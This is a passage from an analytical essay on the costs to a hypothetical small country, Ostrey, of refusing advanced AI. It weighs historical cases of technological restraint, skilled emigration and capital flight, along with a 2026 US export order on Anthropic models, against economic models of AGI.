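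The Choctaw faced the threat of force as well as peaceful pressure, and debt alone would not have driven them from their land. In the same letter, Jefferson wrote that the United States had "only to shut our hand to crush them", and that it would seize the whole country of any nation that went to war. When Choctaw leaders negotiated, there were settlers on their borders and an army behind the settlers. In 1830, after Congress had passed the Indian Removal Act, the Choctaw signed away the last of their land east of the Mississippi, and most of them had to move west.

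The Choctaw were also not practising restraint. They wanted guns and cloth, and many took up cattle farming as the deer disappeared. Their case is relevant to Ostrey because of the order of events: the Choctaw lost their second supplier, the value of their exports fell, and they borrowed to keep buying. Western loans to East Germany later created a similar dependence without any transfer of land. Whether Ostrey would still have something to sell after AGI therefore matters for its security as well as its income.

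### Under three weeks without two AI models

A much more recent case involved no debt and no demand on the foreign buyers. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Fable 5 had more safeguards than Mythos 5, the more powerful model it was based on. Three days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using either model.

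The US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to two of its models, even for the company's own foreign employees, but gave no details of the security concern (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). By several accounts, the order was the first export control on particular AI models instead of chips and other hardware (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026).

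Foreign governments were among the users. According to Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, Canada had gained access to Mythos earlier that month, and Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) described how fear of an American "kill switch" had reached the G7 summit within days.

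The government loosened the order in stages. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. The government then lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions, which all applied to Anthropic. The company agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on rules for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back. Washington had gained leverage over an American company and had asked Canada and Europe for nothing. But the episode showed foreign users what the United States could do if it ever wanted something from them.

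The immediate harm to them was probably modest, since Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed online. But many of those competitors were also American, and in the same month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. A foreign company that had spread its work across three American suppliers would still have depended on one government's permission. An open-weight model, which users can copy and run on their own machines, gives better protection because nobody can switch off the copies.

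Running such a model takes computing power, which is concentrated in a few countries. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found about 75% of the total performance in the United States and 15% in China. By Clayton and colleagues' reasoning, 15% is a large enough alternative to protect a medium-sized buyer, if China has spare capacity and is willing to sell it. These figures are based on where the machines are, but a government can also have leverage over machines abroad through the companies that own them or the chips inside them.

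Europe reacted much as the theory predicts. Some European lawmakers took the shutdown as proof that the European Union needed its own AI, and in October Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, was still describing its effect on Europe's desire for independence. An order can encourage customers to look elsewhere even if it makes no demands.

Ostrey would have come through those weeks rather well, because its hospitals and schools do not use such models. A society that refuses a technology cannot suffer from being cut off from it, but it still depends on the products that others make with it. These are often easier to plan for, since Ostrey can keep a year's worth of medicine in a warehouse, while an online service can stop within hours.

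### Would a partner use leverage against restraint itself?

If Calder objected to Ostrey's rule that teachers must be human, the most likely reason would be lost software sales. If Calder has 30 million people, Ostrey's economy is only 2.5% of the size of Calder's, so Calder as a whole would gain little from opening Ostrey's market. A few software companies might still find it worth lobbying for, especially if they feared that other countries would copy the rule.

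Governments do use trade to put pressure on each other over technology policy. In June 2025 Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American technology firms. Taxing a technology is different from refusing to use it, but a ban would cost the same companies more. The long trade dispute over genetically modified crops is a closer parallel to such a refusal, since it concerned European restrictions on the technology itself.

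Clayton and colleagues suggest that a dominant power also wants other countries to use its products so that its later threats will be stronger. It may even demand that they use fewer of their own. Ostrey's rule denies Calder a powerful future threat by keeping Calder's software out of Ostrey's hospitals. On this view, Calder might push hardest for Ostrey to adopt the software while Ostrey can still easily do without it.

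Yet great powers also use leverage to keep others away from technologies. The United States pressed European governments and companies to stop using telecommunications equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei. Clayton and colleagues point out that each refusal made the equipment less attractive to other countries, since a network is worth more when more people use it. The June 2026 order also kept foreigners from using a technology, in this case an American one. A government that worries about rivals or misuse may welcome a neighbour that voluntarily gives up advanced AI.

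Calder may not need to make a threat. Its companies could start selling medicines only with the software that sets each patient's dose. Ostrey's hospitals would then have to choose between following the rule and getting the medicine, even if nobody in Calder had considered the rule.

Ostrey could also trade away the rule to settle a quarrel about something else. Suppose Calder wants fishing rights and threatens to hold up the medicines until it gets them. Ostrey's fishing towns would fight hard to keep their waters. If Calder's software companies had been asking for access to the hospitals, Ostrey's ministers might offer that instead, because they would lose fewer votes.

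## What happened when open democracies restricted a technology?

Rich democracies sometimes restrict a technology while still trading with countries that use it. The European Union's rules on genetically modified maize and the United States' rules on stem cell research faced only peaceful pressure. These are among the closest modern cases to Ostrey's situation, although each society gave up much less than Ostrey does.

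### Europe's maize and imported soy

EU farmers may grow only one genetically modified crop, MON810, a maize with a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to corn borer caterpillars, which tunnel through the stalks. Spain has almost 70,000 hectares of it, about 95% of the EU total, and Portugal has the rest, according to Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a US Department of Agriculture report. AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* gives a world total of 216 million hectares of genetically modified crops, so the EU has about one hectare in 3,000 of that area. In 2015 the EU let its members ban the growing of even approved modified crops, and 19 of the 28 did so in all or part of their territory.

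Europe also gave up much of the research. Guerrero finds few field trials in Spain and expects no new modified crop to reach the market there within five years, because companies doubt they could ever sell one. Some capital also left Europe. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina, and it stopped developing modified crops solely for European farmers.

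But European livestock eat modified crops every day. The EU imported just over 8.7 million tonnes of soybeans between July 2025 and mid-March 2026, mainly from the United States and Brazil (Biofuels International's *EU soybean imports declined*). Almost all soy grown in those two countries is modified. At a typical yield of 3.5 tonnes per hectare, those beans took about 2.5 million hectares to grow, more than thirty times the area of modified maize in the EU. European buyers also took over half of Brazil's soybean meal exports in 2025, which S&P Global attributes mainly to low prices.

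The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU had stopped approving new genetically modified crops for import or planting in the late 1990s, and American farm groups said this cost them about $300 million a year in maize sales. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had run an undeclared moratorium from 1999 to 2003, which broke trade rules by unduly delaying approvals. It also found that bans in six member countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval for them.

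By then the EU had started approving crops again, mostly for import. Canada and Argentina eventually settled, and the United States never imposed the trade penalties it had asked permission to use. The Commission was still approving crops in December 2025, when it cleared one modified maize and renewed clearance for three other crops, all for food and animal feed (European Commission's *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops* (2025)). The exporters wanted to sell grain, and for the most part they now can. Seed companies cared whether farmers in Austria planted modified seed, but the exporters had much less reason to.

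### The new rules on gene editing

The EU's restraint has since narrowed. Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that crops made with such new techniques fell under the old law on genetically modified organisms. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) reverses much of that. It entered into force in July 2026, but most of it will not apply until July 2028.

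The regulation creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, with limits on the number and size of the genetic changes. The EU will treat them much like ordinary crops, except that organic farmers may not use them and their seeds must carry a label. Category 2 covers all other edited plants, including any that breeders have designed to tolerate weedkillers or produce an insecticide. These remain under the old law, and member countries may still ban farmers from growing them. The old law also still applies to crops with genes from unrelated species, for which the European Parliament and Council saw no need to change the rules.

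Officials openly gave competitiveness as a reason. The regulation lists it among its aims, and the Council, which represents the member governments, spoke of reducing "external dependencies" and ensuring a level playing field for European businesses (ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026)). AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that large seed companies had long sought this result. European farm organisations wanted it too. Much of the pressure therefore came from people inside the EU who wanted tools that their foreign competitors could use.

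The EU also had a practical reason to relax its rules that had little to do with competition. When an edited plant has the same DNA as one from conventional breeding, no laboratory test can tell them apart. The EU could have kept forbidding its own breeders to edit wheat, but it would have struggled to know whether imported wheat was edited. Safe Food Advocacy Europe, a campaign group, objects that the new law will fill the market with edited plants that nobody can detect and no food label will mention.

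The restraint on planting has therefore lasted more than 25 years for the crops that Europeans originally objected to, but the EU has largely dropped it for crops made with a newer technique.

### American stem cells after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell in the body. Scientists grow them in "lines", populations that keep dividing in the laboratory, and starting a line usually means destroying an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal research money to lines that already existed. Scientists could still legally use private or state money to work on newer lines, but those who also had federal grants needed a separate laboratory for that work. Bush had said that more than sixty lines would qualify, but five years later only 21 did, and some of the older ones were deteriorating.

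People soon predicted that scientists would leave. Roger Pedersen, a well-known stem cell researcher, had moved from California to Britain in 2001, but he decided to move before Bush announced the policy. For *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006), Levine surveyed American stem cell scientists in late 2005 and compared them with scientists in less controversial fields. About 34% of the heads of stem cell laboratories thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of those in the other fields. In states with restrictive laws of their own, stem cell scientists rated their chance of leaving about one point higher on a ten-point scale.

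Scientists who leave an institution may still stay in the country, however. In another article, quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), Levine reported that heads of stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as those in other fields to have received a job offer from abroad in the previous year. Levine thought there were too few foreign offers to draw firm conclusions (BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating?*). California accounted for 34% of all the offers that stem cell scientists reported.

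Verginer and Riccaboni (2021), in *Stem cell legislation and its impact on the geographic preferences*, used the addresses on published papers to trace where scientists moved between 1998 and 2008. They compared scientists who worked on human embryonic stem cells with other life scientists. Moves abroad rose briefly in 2003 and then fell back. Verginer and Riccaboni found no conclusive evidence that the policy had driven scientists out of the country.

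California voters had meanwhile approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004, on the same day the country re-elected Bush. Among stem cell scientists who moved to a new city, the share who chose California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then returned to the usual 7%. Lawsuits held up most of the money, and the state made its first grants only in April 2006, so some of these scientists probably moved because the state had promised funding. Connecticut, New Jersey, Illinois and Maryland set up smaller programmes.

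Verginer and Riccaboni think the states prevented an exodus. The timing fits this only partly, because the rise in moves abroad had already disappeared in 2004, and California did not vote until that November. Dates from publications are rough, though, and scientists may have seen the vote coming. But there may also never have been much of an exodus to prevent. When Levine asked laboratory heads what mattered most in choosing a new job, 37% picked the strength of the network of collaborators, and only 15% picked state funding.

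The policy damaged American research even though few people left. In *Are the Foundations of Regional Scientific Advantage Fragile or Robust?*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2009) estimated that American scientists published 35 to 40% fewer papers on human embryonic stem cells than they would have without it. They used research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, as one of their comparisons because it also grew out of an American discovery published in 1998. Most of the loss came between 2001 and 2004, and by 2007 it had almost disappeared at elite universities. Counting emigrants would have missed nearly all of this loss, since scientists who stayed could switch to other topics or lose time setting up a second laboratory.

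Bush's limit lasted less than eight years. In 2006 he vetoed a bill to loosen it, and President Barack Obama lifted it in March 2009. An election ended the policy, though complaints that the United States was falling behind had helped make it unpopular.

An older, narrower rule is still in force. Since 1996 Congress has refused federal money for research that destroys embryos, so the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, cannot fund the creation of new embryonic stem cell lines, though it can fund work on lines that others have created. NIH (2026) paused its approval of new lines in January while it reviewed whether scientists still needed them, but left the 503 approved lines in use. It noted that researchers increasingly use adult cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones. A country gives up much less by restricting a technology once someone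 invents a substitute, although the main international society of stem cell scientists objected that new restrictions would only slow research.

### The delay of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets conditions for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire or lend money to. It covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU as well as European ones (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The Act restricts AI much less than Ostrey does, because a European hospital may use AI to diagnose patients if the system meets the conditions.

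The conditions for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed a delay. The amended law, which took effect in July 2026, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

The EU tightened other parts of the Act. It banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material (AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*), and it gave the Commission's AI Office more power to enforce the rules (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). The new bans suggest that foreign competition is not simply wearing the Act down.

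Officials gave two reasons for the delay. The first was that companies needed technical standards to show that they met the conditions, and those standards were late (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The second was competitiveness. The Commission presented the delay as part of a package to cut costs for businesses and help European firms innovate. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology and investment. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

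It is hard to tell how much late standards and competition each contributed to the delay, because late standards would have justified some delay even if Europe had no competitors. If the standards are ready by the new deadline of December 2027 and the EU postpones the rules again, competition will look like the better explanation.

There is no good evidence that the EU's AI Act drove investment away. Europe already had far less private investment in AI than the United States before the Act existed. Companies did threaten to stay out. In 2024 Meta said it would not release some of its models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A company can make such a threat without support from a foreign government, and the threat worries local firms that want to use the product.

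### Banning the making, buying the product

In these cases, the rules that lasted longest restrict making a product but let people use what others make. EU farmers grow almost no modified crops, but they may feed imported ones to their pigs. NIH will not fund the creation of a new stem cell line, but it will fund research on lines created by private laboratories. Rules that also restricted use did not last as long. The EU's moratorium on approvals, which blocked imports, ended after about five years, and Bush's limit, which kept federally funded scientists from using newer lines, ended after less than eight. The AI Act's high-risk rules also restrict use, and the EU postponed them before they applied.

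This has a plausible political explanation. A ban on making a product hurts would-be producers at home but gives foreign producers a customer without local competitors. A ban on buying it hurts both foreign sellers and local buyers, who then have a reason to campaign together. Guerrero counts livestock farmers and feed companies among the strongest supporters of modified crops in Spain. They can buy what they need now, but they would be formidable opponents of an import ban.

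This arrangement leaves Europe dependent on imported soy that it could not quickly replace, although Brazil would also struggle to replace a customer that takes half its soybean meal. Ostrey has already accepted the same dependence for medicines, and it has less to offer in return.

Whether buying from abroad defeats a ban's purpose depends on what that purpose is. Europeans who worry about modified plants spreading into neighbouring fields can import modified soy without contradiction, but those who think nobody should grow such plants are paying for millions of hectares of them overseas. In Ostrey, people might accept medicines from automated laboratories because their rule concerns who treats the sick. But if half of Ostrey's patients started consulting Calder's software doctors by telephone, the rule would do little more than keep the computers out of Ostrey.

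### How far the cases generalise

The three main restrictions, two in the EU and one in the United States, are too few to establish how often restraint fails. If 63% of all such restrictions eventually failed, three picked at random would still have about a 5% chance of all surviving (0.37³). These three did not all survive intact, and nobody picked them at random. They are famous because people fought over them, whereas few researchers study restrictions that a government quietly dropped or that nobody challenged.

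Each change also had several causes. The EU loosened its rules on gene editing when competitors were using it, scientific advisers thought the old rules were out of date, and inspectors could not detect many of the edited plants. Removing any one of these might have changed the outcome, but there is no comparison case to test this.

These societies are unlike Ostrey. The United States was the world's richest country and a leader in the research it restricted, so scientists who wanted to leave had few better places to go. Many of them could also avoid the federal limit by working in California instead of emigrating. The EU has about 450 million people, and companies will accept considerable restrictions to sell to them.

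The sacrifices were also small. Farming makes up less than 2% of the EU's economy, so even if modified crops raised the value of farm output by a tenth, the EU would be less than 0.2% richer. A voter could support the ban for a lifetime without noticing the cost. Ostrey's people, by contrast, have a quarter of their neighbours' income, and they can see the difference whenever they cross the border.

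## Does losing skilled people and capital matter once machines do the thinking?

Most American stem cell scientists stayed in the country after 2001, but an engineer in Ostrey has far more to gain by leaving. Ordinary emigration is a poor guide to how much Ostrey would lose, because good people tend to leave places that are already in decline. Nazi Germany provides clearer evidence. From 1933 the government dismissed Jewish scholars and political opponents from the universities, regardless of how well their departments were doing, and Allied bombs later wrecked some university buildings and missed others.

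Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how losing scientists and losing buildings to bombing affected departments' research. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with only 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered, but the loss of scientists held departments back in the long run, especially those that had lost star scientists. Science now relies much more on costly equipment, so buildings may matter more than they did then.

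Many of the dismissed chemists went to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, found that American inventors took out 31% more patents after 1933 in the émigrés' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. The émigrés might have picked fields that were about to boom anyway, so Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933 and still found a large increase. The increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted, while established inventors became no more productive. Ostrey may therefore also lose a generation of students when a professor leaves.

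### When emigration helps the people who stay

In the 1970s, most economists who studied skilled emigration thought it harmed the country left behind. *Globalization, Brain Drain, and Development* (Docquier and Rapoport, 2012) reviews four decades of research and reaches a more mixed conclusion, mainly because the chance of a well-paid job abroad encourages people to study, and some of them never emigrate.

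In one example, 20 people in a generation of 100 get degrees. Ten of the graduates emigrate, as do ten of the other 80 people, so graduates make up 10 of the 80 who remain, or 12.5%. Estimates from 127 developing countries suggest that only about 13% of the generation would have studied for degrees if graduates had been no more likely than anyone else to emigrate. The country therefore ends up with almost the same share of graduates as it would have had in that case, even though half its graduates left.

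After a military coup in Fiji in 1987, the new government discriminated against Fijians of Indian descent, and many skilled people among them emigrated. Others studied harder to qualify for Australian and New Zealand visas. Those who remain in Fiji are now better educated than comparable ethnic Fijians, which was not true before the coup.

Ostrey is unlikely to gain from skilled emigration. The countries that gain are mostly ones where fewer than 5% of adults have higher education and fewer than 20% of graduates leave, and Docquier and Rapoport find that more countries lose than gain. Ostrey already trains its own doctors and engineers. It is also small, and small countries tend to lose a larger share of their graduates. In 2000, about 4% of graduates from countries with more than 25 million people lived abroad in OECD countries, which are mostly rich. The figure was about 14% for countries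 of Ostrey's size and 27% for those with fewer than 2.5 million people.

Emigrants also send money home, about $1,000 a year on average for those with a degree and $750 for the rest. They help firms in their old country find customers and investors, and they pass on technical knowledge and foreign political ideas. A poor country that wants to catch up has good reason to welcome all of this. Ostrey would probably welcome the money, but an engineer who tells her family there about Calder's software adds to Calder's cultural pull.

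Studies disagree about whether the emigration of African doctors harms health on the continent. Michael Clemens found that it had no effect on child mortality. Bhargava and Docquier found that adult deaths from AIDS rose by 20% when the doctors' emigration rate doubled. Other simulations suggest that keeping the doctors would achieve little without more nurses, medicines and clinics.

Emigration can also take the most skilled people first. About 5% of British-born graduates were living in the United States in 2000, but 29% of British-born researchers in science and technology were working there. Ahmed Tritah found that this emigration grew least from the European countries that raised research spending most, which suggests that scientists leave partly because they lack job opportunities at home. Ostrey's AI researchers would probably leave first, because the rule has made their work there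 pointless. Ostrey can manage without them much more easily than without its surgeons.

### Why money is hard to keep in

A saver in Ostrey can buy shares in a Calder company in a few minutes, without emigrating. Ostrey's government could limit this, but some money gets past capital controls wherever a country still trades. A timber exporter who sells a shipload in Calder for $100,000 can declare a price of $80,000 and leave the rest in a Calder bank. A company with offices in both countries can have its Calder office overcharge its Ostrey office for advice. China lets each citizen buy only $50,000 of foreign currency a year, yet its reserves fell by about a quarter between mid-2014 and early 2017, partly because money was leaving the country.

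Capital controls can work well in an emergency. Iceland introduced them when its banks collapsed in 2008, and kept most of them until 2017. But they discourage people from bringing money in. Suppose foreign investors can earn 5% a year elsewhere, and see a one in ten chance each year that Ostrey will trap their money and cost them a fifth of it. They will want a return of just over 7%, and won't fund any project in Ostrey that pays less.

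Capital flight does not always make a society poorer. If Ostrey's savers own shares in Calder, the dividends come back to Ostrey. But Ostrey loses the sawmill the money would have built, the jobs there and, if the savers hide their shares, the tax revenue.

### The case that automation ends the problem

Two economic models suggest that AGI would make skilled people much less valuable to the countries that compete for them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat all work as a mass of small tasks. Machines can do some of them, and the share they can do grows. Workers earn a premium as long as they are scarce in the tasks that only people can do. If the stock of capital and the number of workers stay fixed, the premium disappears once machines can do more than this share of tasks:

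K/(K + L),

where K is the stock of capital and L is the amount of labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. Korinek and Suh start with K = 4.6 and L = 1, which puts the threshold at 82%. Beyond it, there are too many workers for the remaining human tasks, so some of them have to compete with machines, and everyone earns what a machine would earn. With these numbers, the wage ends up at a little over a third of its starting level. More investment raises the threshold and can postpone the fall, but it cannot prevent it if machines eventually learn to do everything.

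In one of their simulations, that takes 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before the end of that period, while the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks at the long run, when AI can do all valuable work but computing power is still limited. People can still find jobs, because employing them frees computing power for other uses. But nobody will pay an engineer more than it costs to run software that does the same work. If the software costs $5,000 a year to run, an engineer can earn at most $5,000. Total income keeps growing with computing power, while workers' share of it falls towards zero.

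If machines did the thinking, much of the reason to worry about skilled people leaving would disappear. Calder's companies would stop offering high salaries to Ostrey's engineers, and a country that lost an engineer could run another copy of the software. Most of the benefits of emigration would disappear too, because people would no longer study engineering in the hope of a job in Calder, and emigrants would earn less to send home.

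People might still want to move to Calder if it shared its capital income among all its residents. But the payments would attract fishermen as much as surgeons, so the emigrants would no longer be mainly highly skilled. Calder would also have less reason to admit them, because each newcomer would take a share of the income without adding much to it.

### The replacements Ostrey has refused

The argument assumes that the country losing people is willing to replace them with machines, which Ostrey's rule forbids. When a surgeon leaves, a replacement needs ten years or more of training, and the surgeon who left would have been one of the teachers. The shortage also puts the rule itself at political risk. Software that would end the shortage is already running across the border, so every ward that closes will give Ostrey's voters a reason to repeal the rule.

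Losing skilled people could remove Ostrey's apparent protection from being made worse off by AGI. Restrepo argues that AGI cannot make workers as a group worse off, because they could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce what they produced before. Ostrey would be more or less such a zone. But the argument requires the people in the zone to be a representative sample of the old workforce. If Ostrey kept its farmers and lost its surgeons, it could not produce what it did before.

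The argument also assumes that a small economy can produce everything a large one does, only in smaller amounts. Three million people could not make the full range of modern medicines. Restrepo points out that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land or energy, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. He expects AGI to ease some of these shortages by increasing supply.

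Being needed might also persuade some people to stay. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Ostrey would still need its doctors. Docquier and Rapoport describe a survey of top students from Tonga and Papua New Guinea, many of whom returned home from abroad even though it cost them a lot of money. If Calder's hospitals no longer needed human doctors, some of Ostrey's emigrants might come back, and a few of Calder's doctors might join them.

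### The years before full automation

Skilled people could become more valuable before they become less valuable. When Korinek and Suh allow workers to differ in skill, a shrinking group can still do things machines cannot, and their wages keep rising while most other people's fall. Restrepo finds something similar if automation advances in jumps. People whose skills are still scarce can earn large premiums, which vanish once machines can do all their tasks. Calder would be bidding hardest for Ostrey's best people during those years.

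A few years of this could do lasting damage. Suppose Ostrey has 9,000 doctors and trains just enough to replace those who retire. If another 5% leave each year, it will have about 5,400 after a decade. Salaries in Calder may then collapse, but some of the emigrants will have settled there and others will have retired. Waldinger's results suggest that the institutions they left could take decades to recover, even if Calder stops recruiting.

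The pull of Calder's wages might also return. Korinek and Suh simulate a sudden burst of automation that leaves a long tail of tasks too hard for machines. Wages collapse within a few years, but investment gradually makes workers scarce again, and wages start to grow after about nine years. Ostrey could make the mistake of relaxing when Calder's wages first fall.

### Capital flight when machines do the work

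Investors today have some reason to keep their capital where the workers are. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give the example of hammers, which lose value when there are not enough hands to use them. Once machines can do the work without people, a country's good workers give investors much less reason to keep their money there.

Korinek and Suh model a single economy, but their numbers can give a rough idea of what might happen with two. Suppose Ostrey stays permanently at their starting point, where machines can do 61% of tasks, and Calder automates everything. A unit of capital then earns 0.50 a year in Calder and about 0.16 in Ostrey, before depreciation. If savers can move their capital freely, they will move it to Calder until the capital left in Ostrey also earns 0.50.

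| | Capital in Ostrey | Wage in Ostrey | Output in Ostrey | Ostrey's income, including returns from Calder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stays | 4.60 | 1.40 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Capital moves freely | 1.55 | 0.50 | 1.28 | 2.80 |

Ostrey has automated no extra tasks, yet its wages have fallen 64%, to Calder's level, because its workers have lost two thirds of the equipment that made them productive. Ostrey as a whole is 31% richer because its savers earn so much abroad. A tax of about 39% on the savers' returns would restore the workers' old income and still leave the savers with nearly twice what they had before.

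A real return of 50% is very unlikely, and buildings such as hospitals can't be moved to Calder. Savers would instead stop paying to replace Ostrey's buildings and machines as they wore out. The loss would take years, but it would continue as long as capital earned much more in Calder. A ban on moving capital would protect wages only if it worked, and savers who could triple their returns would try hard to get around it.

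Ostrey's best hope may therefore be to let the capital leave and tax the income it earns. That is difficult for one small country, because savers can hide what they earn or move to Calder themselves. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, singles out their claim that a global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Ostrey cannot impose a global tax. It could ask Calder to report what Ostrey's citizens hold in Calder's banks, as more than a hundred countries and territories already do for one another, but Calder could stop at any time.

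A tax on spending would be easier to collect. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, find that such taxes may become the main source of revenue once AI displaces workers. Such a tax would suit Ostrey because savers who live there have to buy food and pay builders locally, wherever they keep their shares. Ostrey would still lose the revenue if those savers moved away.

Ostrey could also invest abroad on behalf of all its citizens. Norway puts its oil revenue into a public fund that invests only in other countries and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. A similar fund could pay for Ostrey's medicines with dividends from Calder's automated companies. However, Calder could freeze the shares in a dispute, and some of Ostrey's citizens would dislike living off machines they refuse to use.

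### Emigrants as taxpayers, voters and parents

When an engineer emigrates, a country whose machines can do the same work still loses a citizen who paid taxes. If the best-paid tenth of Ostrey's people pay 40% of its income tax and a fifth of them emigrate, the population falls by 2% and income tax revenue by 8%. Israel's kibbutzim, communities that shared their income equally, also had trouble keeping their highest earners. A government can tax the machines that replace its emigrants, but it then depends on capital, which can also leave.

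Emigration could raise or lower voters' support for the rule. If a tenth of the voters leave and all of them oppose the rule, support rises from, for example, 55% to 61%. But the emigrants may go on influencing friends and relatives at home, and some of them may be teachers or priests who supported the rule and left for their children's sake. Machines cannot replace them as believers in the rule or raise the next generation of believers.

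Replacing people with machines could even make a society less concerned about losing them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that AI and robots could break the link between a country's population and its productivity and military power. Political and economic elites would then have less reason to pay for public education or support people who had lost their jobs. Such a country's economy could keep growing while most of its people left. Ostrey's ministers, by contrast, have to care about emigration because they cannot staff a hospital without people.

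### Which technology has the society refused?

Ostrey is badly exposed because its rule covers most skilled work. It needs its doctors and engineers at least as much as it does today, and it cannot use AI, the most obvious replacement for them. Automation in Calder may eventually draw fewer skilled people away from Ostrey, but by then it may be drawing away more of Ostrey's savings. A society that refused AI in all work would be even worse off, since it would also have no AI software to help with its farming or accounts.

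Suppose instead that Ostrey used ordinary AI and refused only the most advanced systems. Korinek and Suh consider a government that limits automation so that wages grow as fast as possible. With their numbers, it lets the share of tasks that only people do shrink by 9% a year. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first but eventually reaches almost everything the economy could have produced.

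Such a society could replace many of its emigrants with software, but it would depend heavily on the people who did the remaining work. Calder would compete for those people until it had automated their tasks too. The government Korinek and Suh describe also has no richer neighbour where savers can invest. With Calder next door, it would need effective capital controls, or a way to tax income from investments abroad, before it could count on rising wages.

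If Ostrey refused some other technology, such as gene editing, rather than AI, it would be much less vulnerable to the flight of skilled people and capital. It could use AI to replace its doctors and engineers, and although its geneticists might leave, many of them would be doing work that Ostrey had decided against anyway. Its own automated companies could pay savers about as much as Calder's did. It would still need enough citizens who believed in the rule, and enough computing power to run the AI. If it rented that power from Calder, a dispute could shut down most of its medical and engineering AI on the same day.

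## What does it cost to stop people leaving?

A government that is losing its doctors may be tempted to keep them by law. Exit restrictions range from the shunning that some religious communities practise to Tokugawa Japan's ban on travel abroad. The best modern evidence about the harshest restrictions comes from East Germany, which fenced its people in from 1961 to 1989. Its position was a harder version of Ostrey's, because it had a richer neighbour that spoke the same language and gave citizenship to any East German who came. But its communist government wanted all the technology it could get, so it was not practising restraint.

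### Exit and voice

Albert Hirschman, who had explained Bulgaria's dependence on Germany, later studied what people do when they are dissatisfied with a firm, an organisation or a state. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he described two responses. People can leave, as a customer does by switching brands, which he called exit, or they can complain or organise with others to get something changed, which he called voice.

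Exit is usually easier, and people who can leave may never learn to use their voice. If a school in Ostrey gets worse, the parents who care most about schooling may be the first to move to Calder, and the school loses the people most likely to make it improve. A government with an unpopular rule may welcome the departure of its critics, as East Germany's did for a time, because the country becomes quieter.

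### Who left before August 1961

According to the Berlin city government's *Construction of the Berlin Wall*, about 2.7 million people left East Germany between its founding in 1949 and the summer of 1961, and around half of them were under 25. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) adds some 875,000 who had left the Soviet occupation zone before 1949, and puts the total at roughly a fifth of the population.

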